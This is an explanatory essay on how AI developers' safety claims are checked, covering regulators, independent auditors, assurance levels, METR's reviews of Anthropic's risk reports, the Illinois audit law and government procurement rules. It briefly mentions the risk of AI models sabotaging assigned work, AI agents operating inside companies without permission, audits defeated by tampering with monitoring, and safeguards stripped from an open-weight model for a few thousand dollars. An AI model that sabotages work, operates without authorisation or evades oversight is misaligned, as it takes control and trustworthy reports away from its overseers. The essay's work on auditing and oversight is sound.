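They do raise the chance of detection, since the FTC can compel companies to produce records that a customer could never see. But for a first deceptive statement, the FTC can usually obtain only an order to stop, and it can then seek fines if the company breaks that order. Even so, Anthropic warned that this investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC demanded testimony on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, who would have grounds to sue if its statements to them proved misleading.

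State governments can also act. On the day the FTC sent its document demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. They alleged that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

Whether such actions make self-attestations more reliable depends on how the authorities choose their targets. An investigation gives a developer a reason to be truthful only if lying would make it noticeably more likely or more expensive. Anthropic told investors that it expected to remain the subject of disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to bear this out. The FTC has said that it will send demands to more organisations.

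## When an outside auditor signs

The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An outside signer can correct the main weakness of self-attestation because the signer earns nothing from a model's release. But a company could keep the promise by hiring a friendly firm, showing it very little and doing nothing with its report.

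### Testing a model and checking a company

Suppose a safety framework requires staff to test each new model for dangerous knowledge of pathogens, and a committee to read the results before it approves the release. An outside biology laboratory with good questions and access to the model could test it again, but would not learn whether the committee had read the results before approving the release. An auditor checking compliance would ask for the test logs, the committee's minutes and the time of the release, and might never query the model.

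The laboratory may find the model harmless even though the company skipped the committee meeting, and skipping it would be a bad sign for the next model. A buyer therefore needs to know whether the outsider tested the model or checked that the company followed its procedures.

So far, outsiders have mostly tested models. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of December 2025 outsiders had paid comparatively little attention to how companies govern themselves, and none were known to have assessed a frontier developer's safety culture.

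*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* argues for checking the company. It covers six questions: who conducts the review, what information the reviewer uses, how to assess compliance, what to disclose outside the company, how a breach should affect development and release, and when to hold the review. If the auditor discovers a breach, such as the committee never having met, the developer could withdraw the model, delay its successor, or merely hold the meeting late. Unless the two sides agree on the response beforehand, the developer will decide at the moment when withdrawing the model costs it the most.

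### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Suppose ten firms are qualified to audit frontier developers, and the developers know that one firm is lenient. If developers choose their own auditors, the lenient firm could win every contract, and the other nine would have to relax their standards or leave the business. If a public body assigns auditors at random, the lenient firm gets about one contract in ten and gains nothing from its leniency.

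Outside assessors can depend on AI developers for access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues report that philanthropy and payments from developers together fund most outside assessment of frontier AI. Even an assessor that takes no money from a developer needs the developer's cooperation to see the next model, and may soften a criticism to keep that cooperation.

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment there. The researchers kept the existing rules for a control group of plants and changed them for the rest. The right-hand column of the table suggests what the same changes might look like in AI.

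| What changed | In Gujarat | At a frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice | The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random | A public body draws the auditor from a list of qualified firms |
| Payment | Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool | Developers pay a levy, and the public body pays the auditor |
| Checks | Independent agencies rechecked a random selection of the auditors' reports | A second team repeats some of the auditor's work without warning |
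| Reward | In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy | The auditor earns more if the second team gets the same results |

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For particulates, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall. Duflo and colleagues concluded that better incentives for auditors can make regulation more effective.

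The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat checks. Pollution is also unusually easy to recheck, because a second team can put a probe into the same chimney, whereas two honest experts could read the same argument about AI risk and disagree. But compliance reviews involve many plain facts, such as whether a meeting took place before a release, and for these the comparison with Gujarat is fairly close.

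Some people expect auditors to stay honest to protect their reputations. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI audits, argues that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed as a result.

Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts and losses in partnerships connected with Enron. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for the previous few years by nearly $600 million, and in December it went bankrupt. Andersen stopped auditing public companies the following year. The risk of such a severe punishment had not deterred its partners from signing, and the punishment came after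 Enron's investors and employees had lost their money.

Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They mention limits in other fields, where a client counts as a threat to independence if it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. But Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion, and Enron provided well under 1% of it, far below either limit. The partners who handled the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did. A limit for AI auditors should therefore also apply to the office or team that does the work.

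Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one way of paying auditors, because they find the evidence thin. Their options include levies on the industry, funds run by regulators, and payment by insurers or by business customers in high-stakes sectors. Insurers have good reason to want accurate findings, since they lose money when an audit is wrong. But an insurer that excludes AI catastrophes from its policies has no financial reason to ask about them, so for the gravest risks, a levy with auditors assigned at random looks like the safer choice.

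### Who checks the auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so has an interest in the answer. The European purchasing scheme at least had accreditation bodies that examined attestors and could strike them off.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with grades and specialities, as well as an "auditor of auditors" that could inspect completed audits and revoke an auditor's credentials. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. Inspecting finished work is probably more useful than examining candidates, since a competent auditor can still do a careless job for a valued client.

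They also want auditors to declare their conflicts of interest and to wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. Strict rules are awkward because many experts in frontier AI have worked for the developers and hold shares in them, which they may be unable to sell quickly while the companies are private. As a compromise, they propose that a lead auditor own no direct stake in the company, while specialists with a stake could help if they disclose it. Recent employees could also do narrow technical work but not lead the audit.

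California passed two laws on AI auditing in 2026. According to the Transparency Coalition, AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Under SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", the proposed name for outside bodies that check AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the country. As described in these sources, neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

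According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with California law and one for systems that went substantially beyond it. The working groups should keep these separate. If developers who only meet the legal requirements receive the same certificate as those who go substantially further, the more careful developers get no credit for their extra effort.

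Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study the licensing of verification organisations and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

### What the auditor may see

An auditor can examine only what it knows about, so Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the company as a whole. They divide the risks into four groups:

- People may misuse a model deliberately, for example to mount a cyberattack.
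- A model may behave in ways that nobody intended, such as deleting important files.
- Outsiders or staff may steal or tamper with a model or other sensitive data.
- People may come to harm through their relationship with an AI system, for example by becoming dependent on it.

For each group, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. The auditor would look at the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and its use, and how people make decisions.

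A narrower audit could miss the biggest risks. A developer may protect its public chatbot well while its researchers use a stronger model with no filters, or secure its public website but leave the servers that store model weights exposed.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor sends questions and reads the answers. Gray-box access adds some information from inside the system, and white-box access gives the auditor the full model, including its weights. Auditors should also be able to test a version without safeguards, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or the safeguards are blocking it.

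For a compliance review, access to people and records is usually more important than access to weights. The auditor needs minutes, incident reports, decision logs and records of computing use, and it needs to choose which staff to interview. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a developer with something to hide does better by refusing than by cooperating.

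### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can write "we found no breach" after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a small number of months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
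| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems, samples of logs, records of computing use and decisions, and staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting of test results, and departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any process or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
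| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, checks on hardware, and short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The level describes the audit, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence in an AAL-3 audit that a developer's safeguards are terrible. A developer that advertises "AAL-3" without the auditor's conclusion has told its customers nothing about its safety.

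Anthropic's promised 14-day wait shows how the levels differ. At AAL-1, an auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements and could attest only that the documents it received show no forbidden use of the model. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare samples of the logs with records of computing use and interview the researchers who wanted the model, but it would still have to assume that nobody was deliberately deceiving it. Ruling out a substantial secret project on unlogged machines would require the continuous monitoring of AAL-3.

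Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for companies at or near the leading edge. For example, they suggest this second group could be companies that have, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be possible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment, and they were very uncertain about both dates. AAL-4 is meant for cases where almost no doubt is acceptable, such as a treaty between the United States and China.

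The recommended minimum, AAL-1, is low for anyone who wants to know whether a company keeps its promises. An AAL-1 audit covers one system and, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, would not count as an audit under some other professions' standards. They give "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment" as an example of an AAL-2 conclusion. A customer who wants an attestation of compliance with a safety framework should therefore ask for AAL-2, at least for the parts of the company that the framework applies to.

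Many of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know what the work involves, but their organisations could gain from more demand for it. The levels are still a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that two auditors working at the same level would reach the same conclusion about the same company.

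### Who reads the report

Under the European purchasing scheme, bidders saw a single sentence while the purchaser kept the findings. Brundage and colleagues would give outsiders much more. The auditor's report should state which risks the auditor examined, what the auditor left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions, and the reasoning behind them. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full text, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

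The company could correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditor would record any objections the company made. This is sensible because auditors make mistakes. But it also gives the company time to press for softer wording, so the record should include any changes the auditor made in response.

A report should also state the conditions that would end its validity, such as a new model version or a change to the filters. Under the proposal, a certificate would expire automatically when one of those conditions occurs. The European certificate, by contrast, lasted three years whatever the purchaser did.

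Developers may also want audit reports for use in court. Brundage and colleagues expect that an audit could help a company show it took reasonable care. That would encourage companies to volunteer for audits, but it would also reward them for finding the least demanding auditor whose report a court would accept. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the digital-rights group CDT, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

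### What outside reviewers have done so far

The most detailed outside reviews with public results are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause particular kinds of catastrophe. METR judged whether the evidence supported that argument, but did not audit Anthropic's compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The first review appeared in October 2025 and covered the risk that Claude models might sabotage the work people give them. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR obtained further confidential evidence in writing and in conversation (METR, 2025). METR agreed that the risk was very low. Because it had seen the redacted passages, it could also comment publicly on Anthropic's reasons for redacting them. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits at AAL-1.

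A similar review of Claude Opus 4.6 followed in March 2026. Anthropic showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version of its report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though further analysis could have improved some parts.

The next review was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research, because the model could not yet replace even a junior researcher at the company. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several faults in the survey. One was that the lowest probability employees could choose for the crucial question was "<50%", so an employee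 who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero.

Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of them had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these employees, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It worried that contacting only the people with alarming answers could make the results look more reassuring.

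METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original evidence. A yes-or-no certificate would have recorded METR's agreement but left out its criticism, which can improve the next risk report.

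The review also shows that such work can be slow and limited. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, finished two versions of its review on 27 April, and published both on 8 May. One version covered the risk report as it stood, and the other took account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR's conclusions did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, or to the risk report's sections on chemical and biological weapons.

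Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR was free to tell people throughout that it was reviewing the report, so they would have noticed if the review was never published. This safeguard was clever but weak, because readers would not have known why the review was missing. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact a review but not veto it.

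METR got better terms for a wider study in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine confidential evidence about how the companies control AI agents. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked at whether AI agents could start operating inside a company without permission. METR expected such operations to become substantially harder to stop in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026.

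Outside review still depends on the developer's own arrangements. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's risk reports, but the blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* reports that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed by May 2025 to commissioning outside reviews of compliance with their frameworks. No frontier developer seems to have published a completed review by December 2026. METR's work shows that a developer can give outsiders access to confidential files and withstand the criticism, but not whether any developer follows its framework.

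### What the law requires

Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release. According to Brundage and colleagues, this requirement applies at least when the companies can find qualified evaluators. The exception is realistic while evaluators are so scarce, but a company that would prefer not to be examined has little reason to search hard. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the Code when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

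Illinois will require every large frontier developer to have an annual audit from 1 January 2028, under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The laws in California and New York do not require one, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The table sets out the rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Question | Rule in Illinois |
| --- | --- |
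| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer may pay, but not on terms that depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| Who accredits the auditor? | The act names nobody, but the auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience of working with experts in frontier model safety |
| What may the auditor see? | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents |
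| What level of assurance? | The act sets none, but refers to generally accepted auditing standards |
| Who reads the report? | The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state |

The contents of the report are a strong point, because a customer would learn far more from them than from the European certificate. The auditor must describe material breaches and the reasons for them, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor must also explain its methods, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

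The rules on how auditors are chosen and paid are weaker. Illinois forbids a fee that depends on the findings, but a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire another firm the next year. This is close to the system that failed in Gujarat. Illinois could improve its system without changing who pays, by assigning auditors from a list and having a second firm recheck some of their work.

The audit covers the section of the act that requires a developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The duty to report safety incidents to the state is in a different section, so an auditor could give a favourable opinion without checking whether the developer had reported every incident. The auditor also judges whether the developer "substantially complied", a phrase the act doesn't define. A reader should look at the list of breaches before relying on the overall verdict.

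The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with revenue above $500 million, the published list of breaches may be a stronger deterrent than the fine. Developers may be able to satisfy the Illinois law by following an equivalent federal one, if it requires comparable audits and Illinois officials designate it as a substitute.

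### The developers' objections

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some things secret, such as training methods that competitors would copy. Rewind 93.5 reported that Illinois legislators amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of confidential information. They also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028. Under the final act, a developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes.

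These limits protect secrets, but an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to compare hundreds of records or defend a finding that the company disputes. A better arrangement would let auditors keep notes on a secure computer inside the company, where a second auditor could later inspect them. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled conditions. An auditor with several clients might still carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally, so the same people should probably not examine two close rivals at once.

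Security is a harder problem, since every outsider with access to a model's weights gives thieves another target. Engineers have tried systems that let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights and keep the tests hidden from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute took part in one such trial, but so far it has covered only small models not in commercial use. Security is much less of an objection to a compliance review, because an auditor can check whether a committee met on a given date without a copy of the weights.

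The cost objection is weak for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. For the smallest company the Illinois act covers, with revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million audit would cost about 0.2% of revenue. Staff time and delays to releases could cost more than the fee. If a start-up had to undergo the same audit, it might decide not to launch a product, which is a good reason to exempt small companies unless their models are unusually dangerous.

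The shortage of auditors is the most serious practical objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. If every developer asked for the highest level of assurance now, nobody could supply it. Assigning auditors at random would also be difficult with so few firms, especially once the rules excluded those with a conflict of interest.

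Auditors from other fields could fill part of the gap. Accounting and security firms already know how to sample records, interview staff and test controls, and could bring in AI specialists where needed. Brundage and colleagues think this could provide broad coverage at the lower levels. One lead auditor would have to take responsibility for the whole report, or each firm could assume another had checked the awkward parts.

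AI also changes faster than the methods for examining it, a concern Krywko raised in the *Scientific American* article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* METR's review took two months, and a developer may release a new model in that time. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance once or twice a year, conducting a review after each major release or incident, and automatically monitoring settings that change from day to day. Gomez and colleagues suggest much the same for internal audit. An auditor who starts with governance has the best chance of finishing before the findings are out of date.

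## When a government purchaser asks or signs

A government can get safety statements from AI developers without passing a law because, as a customer, it can refuse to buy. It can also sign a statement about its own conduct. Suppose a city's benefits office wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing aid. The office could require the supplier to attest to how the developer trained and tested the model, or it could itself attest to how it chose, tested and supervised the chatbot. The office's own attestation is the closest parallel to the 1992 scheme, in which a water company made a statement about how it bought its pumps.

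### What each side could truthfully sign

| Statement | Can the benefits office sign it? | Can the developer sign it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff tried the chatbot on 500 old enquiries before the launch | Yes | No |
| The contract requires a warning when the model changes | Yes | Yes |
| In May, staff read 200 of the chatbot's answers and corrected 14 | Yes | No |
| The developer trained no model on residents' messages | Only that the contract forbids it | Yes |
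| The developer ran its biological weapons tests before release | Only that the developer says so | Yes |

The office wasn't present during training, and it can't tell whether a release committee met by trying out the finished chatbot. If the office writes that it "has obtained the developer's assurance" on these points, the sentence has the same defect as the European certificate, because it stays true even if the developer lied.

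But the office can find out things that the developer doesn't know, such as whether caseworkers accept the chatbot's answers without reading them, or whether residents with poor English get worse advice. An audit of the developer would miss such problems, so a purchaser's attestation is worth having even when the developer has signed one.

US federal agencies already have to do much of the work needed to support such a statement. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it (Department of Energy, 2026). Under M-25-21, agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. AI is high-impact if its output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must document what they did, and OMB can ask for the records. An agency's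 chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but must give written reasons.

The impact assessment must include a review by somebody in the agency who wasn't directly involved in developing the system. But the memorandum doesn't require an outside examiner, so an agency that announced its compliance would still be making a self-attestation. An outside attestor could check these records fairly easily, since most of the questions are about whether somebody did a test or wrote an assessment. But few agencies would probably volunteer. A benefits office has even less to gain from a good certificate than a water company had, because its residents can't apply to a different office. A government that wants such attestations will have to require them, or at least make them a condition of funding.

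### What suppliers have to declare

OMB's main recent instruction on suppliers' statements is M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo to the heads of federal agencies. It carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI" by allowing agencies to buy only large language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026 and bring existing contracts into line (GovExec, 2025). They should ask for enough documentation to judge how suppliers manage risks to truthfulness and neutrality, but should not demand sensitive technical data such as model weights (Federal News Network, *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools*, 2025). Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warns that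 a supplier that falls short may lose the contract or face legal claims.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has written more detailed terms. Its AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026, before formal rulemaking. The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The contractor must also show that it complies, partly through attestations from its subcontractors.

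A contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that substantially weakens the model's safety guardrails, increases its bias or makes it less truthful. The government can run its own automated tests and suspend the model at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause also gives the buyer access to a successor model for testing. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends the same arrangement to private companies. This improves on notice alone, because a benefits office told only that a new model will arrive on Monday still doesn't know whether the chatbot will give the right income limit after the change.

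Other parts of the clause are hard to enforce. The contractor need only use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate, so a wrong answer doesn't prove a breach. If a consultancy sells the city a chatbot built on someone else's model, the consultancy may know no more about the model's training than the city does. Its compliance statement would then rest on the developer's self-attestation and add no evidence.

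California has considered supplier certifications too. On 30 March 2026, its governor gave two state departments 120 days to recommend certifications that would let suppliers "attest to and explain their policies and safeguards" (Newsom, 2026, *Executive Order N-5-26*). The certifications would cover illegal content, biased models, and violations of civil rights and free speech (Governor of California, 2026, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*). The recommendations "may be incorporated" into state contracts. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to re-examine existing contracts. No binding certificate seems to have followed by December.

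Experts working with the European Commission published an updated set of model contract clauses for AI in March 2025. Public bodies can choose whether to use the clauses, which come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. In the full version, the supplier promises to manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and cooperate with audits. The clauses leave subjects such as payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so the purchaser has to decide what the supplier will owe if it breaks a promise.

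The European Single Procurement Document is an older form that covers purchases of every kind. In it, bidders declare that they have no disqualifying convictions or unpaid taxes, and that they have the money and skills for the job. Under the 2014 directive on public purchasing, the purchaser accepts these declarations at first, but normally has to ask the winner for supporting documents before awarding the contract. It can exclude a bidder for serious misrepresentation. Other purchasers may also exclude that bidder for up to three years, unless it shows that it has corrected the problem.

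| Rule | What the supplier declares | Who checks | What follows if it is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-26-04 | How it manages accuracy and neutrality | The agency that buys | Possible termination or legal claims |
| GSA clause | Compliance with the clause, violations, and changes that weaken the model | The contractor vets subcontractors, and the government can test the model | Possible suspension or termination, with some of the removal costs |
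| California's order | Policies on illegal content, bias and civil rights, if the state adopts the certificates | Left to later rules | Left to later rules |
| EU model clauses | That it will manage risks, keep records and allow for oversight | The purchaser, or an auditor it appoints | Correction of the fault, and whatever else the contract provides |
| European Single Procurement Document | Eligibility and capacity | The purchaser, from the winner's documents | Exclusion from bidding |

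None of these rules requires a frontier developer to attest that it followed its safety framework. A purchaser that wants such a statement would have to add the requirement itself, and could do so cheaply by adapting the European form. Every bidder could declare which version of its framework it followed, between which dates and with what exceptions, and only the winner would have to open its records to an audit. If five developers bid and an audit costs $1 million, auditing only the winner saves the bidders $4 million in total.

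A purchaser can quickly check a tax declaration with a tax office, but no public office records whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's staff ran every promised test, and an audit could take months. The purchaser would therefore need to accept a recent audit the developer had already commissioned, or buy an existing model on a short contract while the auditor worked.

### How much a purchaser can demand

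Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, and a ministry wants to spend $20 million on its models. At a 30% profit margin, the developer would make $6 million from the sale. It might agree to a day of interviews, but it would lose money by agreeing to a condition that cost it $10 million, such as a week's delay to an important release. If ten such ministries demanded that condition together, the profit at stake would be $60 million, and the developer would have a good reason to accept.

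Governments therefore gain from asking for the same attestation. GSA planned to add its clause in November to the government-wide contracts through which many agencies buy, which should have more influence than a separate form from each agency. California's governor wants the state to be able to approve suppliers independently of the federal government. This protects the state if it distrusts a federal decision, but a developer asked for fifty different certificates may give each one less attention.

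Even a large purchaser needs an alternative if a supplier refuses to sign. If only three developers can supply a good enough model and all three refuse, the purchaser has to drop the condition, accept a weaker model or do without. The purchaser will usually achieve more by demanding an attestation that at least one good supplier will sign than by demanding a perfect attestation.

A purchaser's position also weakens once its staff rely on the product. The GSA clause lets the government suspend a model at any time, but a benefits office that has dismissed half its telephone staff can hardly do that at short notice. The clause also caps the contractor's share of removal costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the order's value. On a $4 million order with removal costs of $1.5 million, the taxpayer would pay at least $500,000 even though the contractor was at fault.

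The delivery company DoorDash estimated that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could replace most others almost immediately. The purchaser should therefore demand the attestation before signing the contract, and keep a second model tested and ready.

### Models that nobody sells

Some purchasers use models without dealing with the developer. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published its weights. If the benefits office downloads one, there may be no supplier to sign anything.

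Two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives investigated this problem with Chinese models and published their findings on 20 November 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China, 2026). They warn that somebody can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that don't disclose its origin. They compare these models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese network equipment. The chairs expect models to be much harder to trace than radios on a tower.

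The chairs looked closely at three companies. Airbnb runs adapted versions of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba for customer support, and DoorDash has authorised 25 families of Chinese models. Neither had paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Anysphere built the main model in its programming tool, Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

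Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is. Chinese models also accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the preceding year, but many people download a model and never use it. Some of the security evidence came from classified briefings, which outsiders can't examine. Even without this evidence, it is clearly difficult to find someone to sign, because downloading a model doesn't oblige its developer to answer a purchaser's questions.

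The firm that hosts the model can still attest to exactly which file it runs, where it got the file, how it altered the model and which tests it carried out. If the benefits office runs the model on its own computers, it can sign this statement itself. An open-weight model makes attestation easier in one respect, because the office can keep the copy it tested, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it overnight. But neither the host nor the office can vouch for the training, and a developer in another country may have no reason to.

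Safeguards are a particular problem because anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain them. According to the chairs' account, the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu refused about 95% of certain requests as published, but only 3% to 6% after somebody spent an estimated $4,400 on stripping its safeguards. A purchaser would therefore learn little about an altered copy from Zhipu's attestation that its safeguards worked. The same would apply to an American open-weight model.

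The chairs recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and a standard for recording where models come from. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, with narrow exceptions. In November, the Trump administration was considering a milder step, which would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people described the plan to Reuters (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

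A ban would itself depend on attestations about origin. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told 102 civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese company DeepSeek and to remove its software, including other companies' applications built on it (*Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). An agency can comply only if its suppliers truthfully say which models their applications contain. A supplier that bought a component from someone who had renamed the model may not know.

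The order cites the risk that federal data could reach China. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own online service, but a copy on an agency's disconnected servers couldn't send data anywhere. The copy could still pose other dangers, since researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) reports the Chinese government's objection that the United States is stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies.

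A ban also costs money, because the best American open-weight model came tenth in the most recent ranking the chairs consulted, behind six Chinese ones. A purchaser would need to know a supplier's nationality and also whether it tested its model properly, since nationality doesn't show that.

GSA's clause treats models differently according to how much the developer has published. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had complained that the June draft might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). In the final version, contractors don't have to pass the requirements on foreign control down to models whose developers publish the weights, code and training data. The exception doesn't cover models whose developers publish only the weights. This distinction is sensible because outsiders can examine published training data, although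 they may not have done so.

### When the purchaser wants fewer limits

Purchasers sometimes want fewer safeguards than the developer offers. The US military began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February.

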